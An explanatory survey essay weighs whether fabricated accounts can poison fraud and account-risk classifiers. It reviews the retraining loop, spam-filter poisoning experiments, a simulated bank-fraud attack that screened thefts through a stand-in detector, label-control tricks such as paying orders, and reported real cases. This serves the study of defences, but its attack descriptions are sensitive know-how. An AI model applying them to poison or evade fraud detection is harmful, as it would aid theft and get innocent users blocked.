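# Poisoning a fraud or risk classifier with fabricated accounts: feasibility and the design choices that limit the damage

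## How an account-risk classifier learns

An account-risk classifier is a model that scores how likely each account or transaction is to be fraudulent or abusive. Banks use these models to screen applications for new accounts, card issuers use them to screen payments, and social networks and AI services use them to find users who may be sending spam or running scams. The operator fits the model to past accounts with recorded outcomes instead of writing its criteria by hand, and refits it periodically because customers and fraudsters both change their habits.

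Retraining gives outsiders some influence over the model, because anyone who can open an account can add an example to the data the next version learns from. An attacker with many fabricated accounts could try to make fraud look ordinary, or to make an innocent phrase or habit look like fraud so that the operator blocks the real people who share it. Changing what a model learns by placing chosen examples in its training data is called data poisoning. Researchers disagree about how practical it is against a working fraud system, and much of the disagreement is about details of the training loop.

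### The training loop

The loop starts with account activity, such as submitting an application, making a payment or sending a friend request. Software turns this activity into features, the measured properties that the classifier takes as input. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) released six artificial datasets modelled on the online account applications of a large consumer bank, each with a million applications and 30 features per application. Applicants supply some of the features, such as employment status. The bank works out others, such as whether the phone number is valid or how often applications come from the same postcode. Between 0.85 and 1.5 per cent of the applications are fraudulent, depending on the month.

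Other systems measure an account by its history or its connections. According to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023), payment-fraud systems usually combine many transactions into one feature, so its value depends on how the customer has used the account in the past. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier at Facebook that computes more than 20,000 features per account from the friends, groups and devices linked to it, including the average age of the account's friends. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, cites work in which even basic models identified fake accounts once they had the right features, and other work in which the timing of posts worked better than static profile details.

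The model reduces the features to a score. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the application or the platform blocks the account, so setting the threshold means choosing how many innocent people to block. In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied account-opening fraud at a large retail bank. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5 per cent, which means the model flagged 5 per cent of legitimate applications. This is the usual ceiling for banks that do not want to drive customers away. Only about 1 per cent of the applications in their data were fraudulent, so 100,000 applications would include about 1,000 frauds and 99,000 honest applications. Flagging 5 per cent of the honest ones would turn away 4,950 people, or nearly five for each fraudster even if the model caught every fraud.

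Training needs a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", for each past account, and these labels come late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a real system. Only 1 per cent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 per cent within a day, and a large majority only after a week to ten days. Operators therefore wait for a set period, the label window, before they count an account with no recorded fraud as legitimate. Some also use faster verdicts. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a weighted combination of two models, one trained on delayed labels and the other on investigators' feedback about recent alerts. Facebook trains on verdicts from specialists, who label a sample of the accounts flagged by detection signals and review appeals from blocked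 users.

The operator then retrains the model, because models in this field go stale. Pombal and colleagues show one way this happens. They added two artificial features that made fraud easy to spot within one group of applicants, then made those features useless in the test months, as if the fraudsters had adapted. Performance fell because the models had concentrated on the two features and failed to learn some useful patterns in the rest of the data.

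The operator's actions also shape the next training set. When a bank refuses an application, no account is opened, so nobody finds out whether the applicant was a fraudster. Pombal and colleagues report that operators still commonly reuse these refusals as examples of fraud. They simulated this practice in monthly rounds, training each new model on the frauds that earlier models had missed and everything that those models had flagged, rightly or wrongly. An operator would believe that the model was flagging 5 per cent of honest applicants, but by the last round it was flagging 30 per cent of honest older applicants. The experiment involved no attacker, but it suggests that a fabricated account flagged by the model may stay in the training data as an example of fraud without anyone having checked it.

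### Linear and nonlinear models

The simplest model in common use is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the features, $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the weights learned in training, and $b$ is a starting level. Such a model is linear, meaning that each feature moves the total by a fixed amount per unit, regardless of the other features. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for accounts that use a certain phrase and 0 for the rest. Using the phrase then adds $w_1$ to the total whether the account is ten years old or opened this morning.

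In a nonlinear model, the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, the phrase might count heavily against a new account with no friends but not at all against an old one. Boosted trees and neural networks both allow this. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a number, and boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones left. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, and each layer recombines the outputs of the one before.

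Both bank studies mainly used LightGBM, a software library for boosted trees. Jesus and colleagues also ran logistic regression and random forests (large sets of separately trained trees) to see whether they used the same features. Facebook's classifier has two stages. In the version that Xu and colleagues evaluated, the first stage was a neural network trained on over 30 million approximate labels from automatic detection systems and user reports. It reduced the features to roughly a hundred numbers. The second stage used boosted trees, trained on those numbers and 240,000 labels from human reviewers, to produce a separate score for each type of abuse.

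In a linear model, whatever weight a phrase picks up applies to everyone who uses it. A nonlinear model may tie the phrase to other traits the fabricated accounts share, in which case real users without those traits could be unaffected. Nonlinearity doesn't guarantee this protection, and a single feature can come to dominate even without an attack. One of Facebook's experimental spam models included a feature for whether a user had posted a link. Because spammers post links much more often than other people do, that feature dominated, and the model classified almost everyone who posted links as abusive, which is the kind of error an attacker trying to get innocent users blocked would want. Xu and colleagues attributed it to bias in the training data.

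### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's aims

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for attacks of this kind. It is the current edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training, and evasion happens after deployment. A fraudster who rewords a scam message until it gets through today's filter is practising evasion, which leaves the filter unchanged, whereas poisoning is an attempt to change next month's filter. NIST also has a category for model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's internal parameters, but opening accounts does not give an attacker access to those.

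When a classifier is retrained on data from its own users, evading it can also poison it. If a fraudulent account gets past the current model and nobody reports it before the label window closes, it enters the next training set as an example of a legitimate account, whether or not its owner meant to change the model.

An attacker could have several aims in poisoning the classifier. False-positive poisoning makes it flag innocent accounts that share a chosen feature. The victims might be a competitor's customers or a community with distinctive phrasing. False-negative poisoning makes the classifier pass fraudulent accounts, which is more obviously profitable. An attacker might also want to degrade the classifier in general, making it so unreliable that the operator has to stop using it.

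NIST's terms only partly match these aims. Availability poisoning corresponds to general degradation because it makes the model worse on all inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators can usually detect it because standard performance measures drop. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a small number of chosen cases. A variant called subpopulation poisoning targets every case that shares certain features, and it is the nearest NIST term for an attack on the users of a phrase. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training data and later adds it to the inputs meant to get through. False-negative poisoning with a phrase fits this description because training on the fabricated accounts leads the model to associate the phrase with honest users, and the attacker then uses the phrase in the accounts used for fraud. In the false-positive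 version, the attacker doesn't need to add the phrase later because the victims already use it.

Authors also disagree about the broader categories of integrity and availability attacks. NIST classifies poisoning that affects a chosen set of cases as an integrity violation, whether it causes false positives or false negatives. Lunghi and colleagues treat false positives as a way to attack availability, because legitimate customers lose the service, and false negatives as a way to attack integrity. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey whose framework inspired NIST's classification of poisoning, classifies attacks separately by what they violate, which cases they affect and whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer. Under that scheme, an attack on people who use a particular phrase would probably count as a targeted, error-specific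 attack on availability. The terms "false-positive poisoning" and "false-negative poisoning" avoid this ambiguity.

Whoever runs a fabricated account can choose its features, within limits, but not its label. The classifier's operator assigns the label using complaints, investigations and automatic rules. NIST calls this restriction on the attacker a "label limit", and calls attacks carried out under it clean-label poisoning. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine each file's label.

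Much published work assumes a stronger attacker than someone who can only open accounts, so its results do not carry over directly. NIST describes ordinary poisoning as including control over the labels of the poisoned examples, and the subpopulation attack works by flipping labels in tabular data, the kind that banks hold. Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, but they consider them the more realistic threat.

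The attacker can still behave in a way that leads to a particular label. An account that openly sends scams will probably be labeled fraud, and one that stays quiet until the label window closes will usually be labeled legitimate. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early precedent from 2008, in which researchers wrote spam emails full of words that appear in legitimate mail. Spam filters trained on these emails went on to reject more legitimate mail. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the filter's algorithm, features and training data. An outsider with a batch of accounts would know far less, perhaps only which of them the platform had blocked.

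### A running example

The worked example uses an invented platform and invented figures, though its overall fraud rate is close to that in the bank data of Jesus and colleagues.

| Accounts in the training data | Total | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts that use a rare phrase | 200 | 2 |
| Accounts that use a common phrase | 50,000 | 500 |

Each phrase is a feature that is either present or absent. It could be a greeting in messages or a line in a profile. Neither phrase is connected with fraud, and the fraudulent accounts that use them do so by chance. The operator assigns every label. The counts describe the training data before an attacker adds any fabricated accounts.

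## The case that fabricated accounts can poison it

The argument that outsiders can poison a risk classifier rests on four premises:

1. The operator trains the classifier on its own users' activity, so anyone who opens accounts can supply training examples.
2. Labels follow behaviour, and the attacker chooses how the fabricated accounts behave.
3. A small number of poisoned examples can change the decisions the attacker cares about.
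4. Retraining is automatic, so the model learns from most examples before anyone has looked at them.

If all four claims hold for a particular platform, an outsider can change its classifier by opening accounts and waiting. Most published experiments test the claim about small numbers. They tend to assume that the attacker's examples reach the training data with a useful label, so they provide less evidence about whether an attacker could arrange that.

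### Spam filters

The earliest evidence comes from email, where a filter learns from messages that strangers write. Many spam filters of the early 2000s were Bayesian. They counted how often each word had appeared in a user's spam and legitimate mail, then combined the evidence from the words in a new message to estimate the probability that it was spam.

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on a spam filter called POPFile that he had presented at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a hidden image that revealed whether the message had arrived. He trained a second filter on the results and found a small set of words that would get spam past the first. The second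 attack worked, but it was evasion rather than poisoning, because the filter he trained was the attacker's and the victim's filter did not need to change.

Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd came closer to poisoning in the same year. As Graham-Cumming reports, they added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Its precision, the share of messages classified as spam that were spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. The filter had learned to associate everyday words with spam, so it rejected more legitimate mail. However, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek found in 2005 that retraining a filter defeated all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained attack messages.

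Graham-Cumming then tried a poisoning attack of his own on a filter that retrained on every message, using its own verdict as the label. He sent it spam messages that each contained one made-up word. These filled the filter's records with unique words, which lowered the spam probability of every real word. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages, a hundred for each genuine spam message in the test, to reduce the share of spam caught from 99.8 per cent to just under 97 per cent. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

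A few months later, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) demonstrated an attack that needed only three messages. It worked because POPFile counted every repetition of a word in a message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming picked an ordinary email that the filter accepted, then sent three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", repeated 1,000 times. These words were slightly more common in legitimate mail, so the repetition made POPFile accept all three messages. When the user corrected the mistake, as the software encouraged users to do, the spam counts for those words jumped, and POPFile began to classify the ordinary email as spam.

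The victim supplied the label in this attack, and the attacker could predict it. But the attack needed so few messages only because POPFile counted every repetition of a word. Other filters counted each word once per message, and a cap on repetitions would have stopped the attack. A risk classifier might have a similar weakness if one account could raise a feature's value without limit, for instance by sending the same phrase thousands of times.

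Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, which did not have that weakness. Their attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and every attack message entered the training data labelled as spam. This resembles the position of someone whose fabricated accounts always get caught. SpamBayes gave each word a raw score based on how common it was in each kind of mail:

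$$\text{raw score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter pulled the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, combined the scores of the most indicative words in each message, and classified the message as "spam", "legitimate" or "unsure".

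Suppose, as an invented example, that the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.09, which counts in a message's favour. If the attacker adds 100 spam messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.67 and the word counts against a message. The attack has much less effect on a word that already appears in 500 spam messages and 2,500 legitimate ones, where 100 added messages raise the score only from 0.17 to 0.19.

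In the spam filter SpamBayes, adding one word to an attack message did not weaken the effect of any other word, so the attacker could include as many as would fit. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack put tens of thousands of words in each message. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection. About a hundred attack messages, or 1 per cent of the training data, were enough to make the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That test used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

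This appears to be the 2008 precedent in the NIST taxonomy, though the dictionary attack needed much less knowledge than NIST's description implies, since a word list in the victim's language was enough. The figure of 1 per cent makes the attack sound smaller than it was, because at 2 per cent of messages the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. The attack has no close equivalent among fabricated accounts, because an account cannot have every occupation, device and postcode at once in the way that an email can contain a whole dictionary.

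The focused attack is a better comparison. It aimed to block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained words the email was likely to use. Nelson and colleagues chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who could guess only 30 per cent of the words in a target changed how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets. (The paper describes 300 messages as 16 per cent of the original training data, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time.

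An attacker who wants a platform to block people who use a particular phrase has less to guess than one who wants a filter to block a particular email, because the attacker picks the phrase. But the phrase may be only one of thousands of features in an account-risk classifier, and the attacker cannot poison the rest of a stranger's history. An email is mostly words, so poisoning a good share of them changes most of the evidence the filter has.

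### The attack on bank-fraud detectors

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) turned to banking in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, which they believed was the first study of poisoning against fraud detection. They used online transfers from an Italian bank, giving the simulated bank 475,767 transfers made by 58,508 customers between October 2014 and February 2015, and the attacker 588,211 older ones. Almost all the legitimate transfers were real, but the researchers had few real frauds, so they generated most of the fraudulent transfers with a procedure that banking experts had checked. Fraud made up about 1 per cent of the bank's data.

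The attacker controlled thirty customers' accounts and could read their past transfers and send new ones in their names. The attacker first tested each planned theft on a stand-in for the bank's detector, trained on the older data. If the stand-in flagged the transfer, the attacker reduced the amount and tried again. The stand-in rejected about nine in ten drafted transfers, and the attacker sent the rest to the bank. When the bank's detector also accepted a transfer, the attacker got the money, and the theft entered the training data as an example of legitimate behaviour. The attacker then waited for the bank to retrain the detector before sending more and larger transfers. If the detector flagged any of them, the bank froze that customer's account.

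Each simulation covered two months, with retraining every one or two weeks. The researchers gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- **None:** the attacker had some of the victims' past transfers but knew nothing about the bank's detector.
- **Partial:** the attacker also knew which features the detector used and how often the bank retrained it.
- **Full:** the attacker had an exact copy of the detector.

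They also varied how quickly the attacker raised the amounts, and averaged three runs of each combination. Five of the six detectors were a logistic regression, a small neural network, a random forest, XGBoost (a boosted-tree system) and a linear support vector machine (which separates fraud from legitimate transfers with a flat boundary). The sixth was an active-learning system that combined the random forest with a model designed to detect unusual transfers.

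The table gives the results for the attacker who raised the amounts fastest, against a bank that retrained every two weeks. "Protected" is the share of the thirty victims whose accounts the bank froze at some point.

| Detector | Stolen, no knowledge | Protected, no knowledge | Stolen, partial knowledge | Protected, partial knowledge | Stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €62,549 | 84% | €60,338 | 87% | €279,612 |
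| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €105,473 | 87% | €347,093 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €371,697 | 63% | €871,092 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €190,480 | 77% | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €310,000 | 80% | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €304,903 | 58% | €1,029,231 |

An attacker with full knowledge was never caught. Partial knowledge gave no consistent advantage over none, and the choice of detector mattered more. An attacker with no knowledge stole more than five times as much from the support vector machine as from the random forest. Across all strategies with partial or no knowledge, the total stolen ranged from about €42,000 to €388,000.

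Paladini and colleagues use "detection rate" to mean the share of victims protected, not the share of frauds caught. In a test with a detection rate of 91 per cent, 49 per cent of the fraudulent transfers the attacker submitted still got through. This is possible because the bank could let several thefts from a customer pass before it protected that customer.

Very few examples were poisoned. The results list poisoning rates such as "135.20%" under a heading that scales them by $10^{-4}$, so the actual rate is 0.0135 per cent, or about 64 of the 475,767 transfers. An attacker with no or partial knowledge got between about 55 and 114 fraudulent transfers into the data, and one with full knowledge got in up to about 200. The amount stolen also fits this interpretation of the rates, since the attacker took €62,549 in the test with 64 transfers, a little under €1,000 per transfer.

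The experiment does not show how much those few transfers changed the detector. It did not test the same attack against a bank that never retrained, so evasion alone might explain much of the theft. The amount stolen each week grew, as it would if the poisoning worked, but the attacker planned to raise the amounts anyway. Undetected thefts also became part of the victim's history, and some detectors compared each transfer with the customer's average over the past 30 days. A large transfer could therefore look less unusual after several others even if the model had stayed the same.

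If poisoning were driving the results, more frequent retraining should usually have helped the attacker. For most detectors, retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference. The exception was the neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, where weekly retraining raised thefts to between €728,843 and €913,697, nearly double the totals with retraining every two weeks. This is the study's clearest sign that retraining itself may have helped the attacker, though it comes from the least realistic attacker.

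The study's attacker also hijacked real customers' accounts, which gave it established histories to imitate that a newly fabricated account wouldn't have. The attacker's stand-in for the detector had learned from the same bank's transfers, so it may have been a closer match than an outsider could build. The simulation also assumed that only the detector could protect a victim. Real customers would probably notice missing money within two months, and their complaints would correct some of the labels. The owner of a fabricated account won't report the transfers, but there is also nobody to steal from, so the attacker would have to spend money on the poisoning and recover it through later fraud.

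Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure, training the detectors on imitation attacks, which reduced the losses in most of their tests.

### Fake-account and shop-fraud detectors

A 2020 experiment poisoned a classifier that detects fake Twitter accounts. The classifier combined many small decision trees and used account details such as region, language and number of followers. The researchers poisoned its training data in two ways, by changing the labels of existing fake accounts and by adding altered copies of existing entries marked as legitimate. Accuracy, which was above 80 per cent before the attack, fell by 30 per cent on average. When the classifier trained on the whole dataset at once, the added entries reduced its accuracy to below 40 per cent, which is worse than guessing if the two classes are the same size.

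The added entries are the closest match to fabricated accounts in any of these experiments, because each represents an account the attacker invented. But the researchers wrote the entries and their labels straight into the training data, so they did not have to register the accounts or keep them running until Twitter decided they were genuine. The result shows that such a classifier is fragile once bad examples are in its training data, but not how an outsider would get them there.

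*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites an experiment in which flipping 5 per cent of the labels in a set of insurance claims cut the share of frauds the model caught from 88 to 47 per cent. The attacker chose the labels at random and needed no knowledge of the model. This differs from fabricating accounts, because a policyholder cannot normally change the labels on other people's claims. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) is even further from the case of fabricated accounts. It studies models of transaction histories, but its attacker plants the backdoor by altering the model's weights or structure.

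F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action*, a 2021 demonstration, deals more directly with how an attacker gets the label they want. It describes an online shop whose classifier predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. The shop labels paid orders legitimate and unpaid orders fraudulent, so an attacker can choose the label by deciding whether to pay. To prepare a later fraud, the attacker places and pays for orders with the same name, address and other details that the fraudulent orders will use. The attacker might also change an old label by paying late or complaining to customer support.

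F-Secure researcher Samuel Marchal made the measurements in a much simpler setting than a shop, using 200 artificial data points with two features each. He used an algorithm to find the most damaging points to add, which requires good knowledge of the model and its training data. To change the classification of one chosen point, he needed 21 poisoned points against logistic regression and 12 against a support vector machine with a curved boundary. These made up about 10 and 6 per cent of the resulting training data, far above the rates in the bank simulation.

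Lowering the models' overall accuracy took more poisoned data. According to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, an account of the same experiment, this attack used 100 poisoned points, a third of the final training set. The support vector machine's accuracy fell from 95 to 81.5 per cent. Logistic regression's fell from 91.5 per cent to 53 per cent in F-Secure's account and to 56 per cent in Help Net Security's. The experiment is good evidence that a customer can control a label by paying, but it gives little indication of how many orders it would take to poison a real shop's classifier.

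### Reported cases outside the laboratory

Attackers have tried to influence working classifiers, though public sources document more attempts than measured successes. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is false-negative poisoning through user feedback. It is the closest of the reported cases to an attack with fabricated accounts, because a group that controls many accounts can submit many reports. Bursztein's description shows that organised spammers thought the method worth trying, but not how far they moved the filter.

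MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a 2020 case involving VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files and security companies share the results. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone, for unknown reasons, had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and uploaded them within a short time. Some of the variants did not even run, but the service's scanners assigned them to the same family. Security companies train detectors on files from this service, so the uploads could have distorted what those detectors learned.

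The most serious allegation is that Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, secretly tried to make rivals' products treat harmless files as malicious. Two former employees told Reuters this in a report published in August 2015. They said that staff added malicious-looking code to common software files and submitted the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal, expecting competitors to start flagging the clean originals as well. Kaspersky denied this. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had earlier told Reuters that unknown parties had tried to induce false positives in their products, but they did not confirm that Kaspersky was responsible.

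## The sceptical case and the view that design decides

Sceptics accept that bad training data makes a bad classifier, but they doubt that an outsider could get enough of it into a working fraud system or would find the effort worthwhile. In their paper on real-world fraud detection, Lunghi and colleagues briefly argue that the training set is generally not available online, and that payment systems process so many transactions that even numerous fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to affect the model. They give this as a reason to study evasion instead, and they do not test it. But the obstacles they list for evasion, such as unknown features and slow feedback, would also hinder poisoning.

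### Access and volume

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6 per cent said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6 per cent said that the data was public. These figures suggest that an attacker could not poison most models by editing the dataset directly.

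Someone with fabricated accounts doesn't need to do that, because using the service adds to the data. A practitioner whose fraud model trains on customers' payments could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access, so the 71.6 per cent may include systems that fabricated accounts could reach. Grosse and colleagues make a similar point about public data, which an attacker could alter before a company collects it. Among respondents whose training data was inaccessible, only 47.1 per cent said none of it came from public sources.

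The argument from volume is strong against an attacker who wants to change the model as a whole, since a few hundred accounts are a tiny share of several million. Researchers have often avoided this problem in published attacks by assuming that the attacker controls a much larger share. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 16 poisoning papers, mainly about images. In 13 of them, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three, more. Few of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed took between 10 and 30 per cent of their data from public sources, and most took either very little or a great deal.

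Lunghi and colleagues weaken their own argument later in the paper by pointing out that the most recent data can have a disproportionate effect when an operator retrains a classifier, which may partly solve the attacker's problem of scale. Total volume also matters less if the attacker has a narrow target. In the worked example, only 200 of the million accounts use the rare phrase, so the rest provide little evidence about what the phrase means.

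### Hidden features, labels and slow feedback

Even an attacker who can add examples may not know how the classifier will represent them. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) explains why such examples are harder to craft in banking than in image recognition. A bank's features combine each transfer with the customer's earlier ones, so an attacker who has calculated which features would look innocent must still find a transfer that produces them, and there may not be one. For example, no payment can give an account a high total for the day and a low total for the month, because the day's spending counts towards both.

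Some features are also hidden from the attacker or outside their control. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of the average number of frauds at a payment terminal over the last few days, which customers and fraudsters generally don't know.

Carminati and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by drafting transfers and screening them with a stand-in detector, as the attacker did in Paladini and colleagues' experiment, instead of working back from the features. They tested the method on two sets of real transfers from a banking group, with synthetic frauds added to train the detectors. Between 60 and 100 per cent of the attacks evaded detection, depending on the detector. Extra knowledge of the bank's system made little difference unless the attacker knew everything about it. Keeping features secret therefore gave the bank limited protection, at least against an attacker who had a month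 of the victim's transactions and a similar dataset to learn from.

That experiment tested evasion, and its lesson only partly applies to fabricated accounts. Their operator creates the whole account history, which takes time but avoids having to work around a stranger's past spending. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to someone who wants the classifier to flag a particular phrase. If the classifier doesn't measure the phrase or anything closely related to it, no number of fabricated accounts will make it penalise the phrase, and the attacker may have no way to find out what the classifier measures.

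Sceptics also point out that the institution assigns the labels. An attacker can still influence them through the accounts' behaviour, as in F-Secure's example of paid and unpaid orders, but the degree of influence depends on what evidence the institution uses and how long it waits before labelling an account.

Slow feedback adds to the attacker's uncertainty. Lunghi and colleagues note that a bank may allow a transaction but block the card days later, after an investigator reviews it. The attacker can't tell straight away whether a payment succeeded, and the operator may have changed the model by the time the answer arrives. Automatic checks also limit how often anyone can use a card to test the system. An attacker with unlimited cards could use each one once and avoid most of these problems. Lunghi and colleagues don't consider that realistic, but they leave open how many cards a serious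 attack would need.

These delays hinder an attacker who needs to adjust the attack while it is under way, but they matter less to one who can plan it in advance, as in the dictionary attack on spam filters. Feedback may also be quicker outside banking. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), one practitioner reported that users tried different comments to see which triggered the company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they had learned.

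### Whether evasion is cheaper

An attack can be possible without being worth the effort. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against more sophisticated ones. (The gradients in the title are calculations that show how to change an input to alter a model's output.) The team included researchers from industry and universities.

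Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence includes a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. When the researchers examined a small sample of the others, they found tricks that had been known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their knowledge of phishing.

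This is good evidence that evasion often takes little effort. It is weaker evidence about poisoning, because inspecting the pages that reach a detector cannot show whether someone tampered with its training data. Still, the economic argument is persuasive for a fraudster who only wants to get payments through. They have little reason to fabricate accounts and wait for the next retraining if rewording a message or lowering an amount works today.

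The argument is much weaker for false-positive poisoning. Evasion only changes how the classifier treats the attacker's own accounts, so it can't get innocent people blocked. An attacker with that aim might still find an easier method than poisoning, such as filing false complaints about the victims.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms and two banks. Ten organisations named poisoning as the attack on machine learning that would affect them most, more than named any other attack. Kumar and colleagues suggest this may reflect the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day. Yet only six organisations were ready to assign staff to work on attacks on machine learning. One security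 analyst, who was more worried about targeted phishing and malware, said such attacks looked "futuristic".

Those interviews measured concern, whereas in their 2022 survey Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had actually circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but many of them described data breaches or other ordinary security problems. Only two described poisoning, and one of them gave almost no detail. The other said that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and had stalled or sabotaged the work. This is a real case of poisoning, but those employees already controlled the labels, and sceptics say outsiders lack that control.

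A third respondent described an accident that looked like poisoning. One family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter. The incident suggests that a security classifier can perform worse, even without an attack, when filtering fails and one kind of example becomes too common in its training data.

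Practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant to them most often said that outsiders had no access to the data (14 replies). They also doubted that anyone would want to attack (eight) or said that people reviewed the data (five). These reasons are sensible for a company that collects its own clinical data, as one respondent's did, but they apply less well to a platform that learns from anyone who signs up.

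This is weak evidence about banks, because only about 7 of the 139 respondents in the 2022 survey and 13 of the 271 in the 2023 survey worked in finance or insurance. More recent surveys have not filled this gap. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but the sample is too small to show how often such attacks happen.

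### What the shortage of documented cases shows

Public records contain few attacks on AI systems, let alone poisoning attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares the main databases in a table updated to July 2026. MITRE's collection had 31 case studies, and a set of anonymous reports gathered by Grosse and colleagues had 32. Some databases are far larger, but they mix attacks with other kinds of AI failure. The table does not count poisoning cases separately.

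Even the short lists may overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE. It classes some as doubtful, including attacks that would not have achieved a real attacker's goals and attacks that academics carried out without malice.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) still describes documented incidents as relatively few. It says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and by Grosse. This is therefore better read as a sign that expert opinion has held steady than as new evidence. The paper also argues that operators should prepare for the rarer attacks because the harm could be severe.

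The fewer attacks come to light, the less the shortage of cases proves. If attackers poisoned 100 classifiers, and operators noticed one attack in ten and disclosed one in ten of those, the public record would contain a single case. These figures are invented, and the true rates of detection and disclosure are unknown. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. There are still reasons to think that both rates are low. Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 organisations that answered said they lacked the right tools. Bieringer and colleagues note that most incident databases draw on media reports and contain few first-hand accounts from the organisations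 affected.

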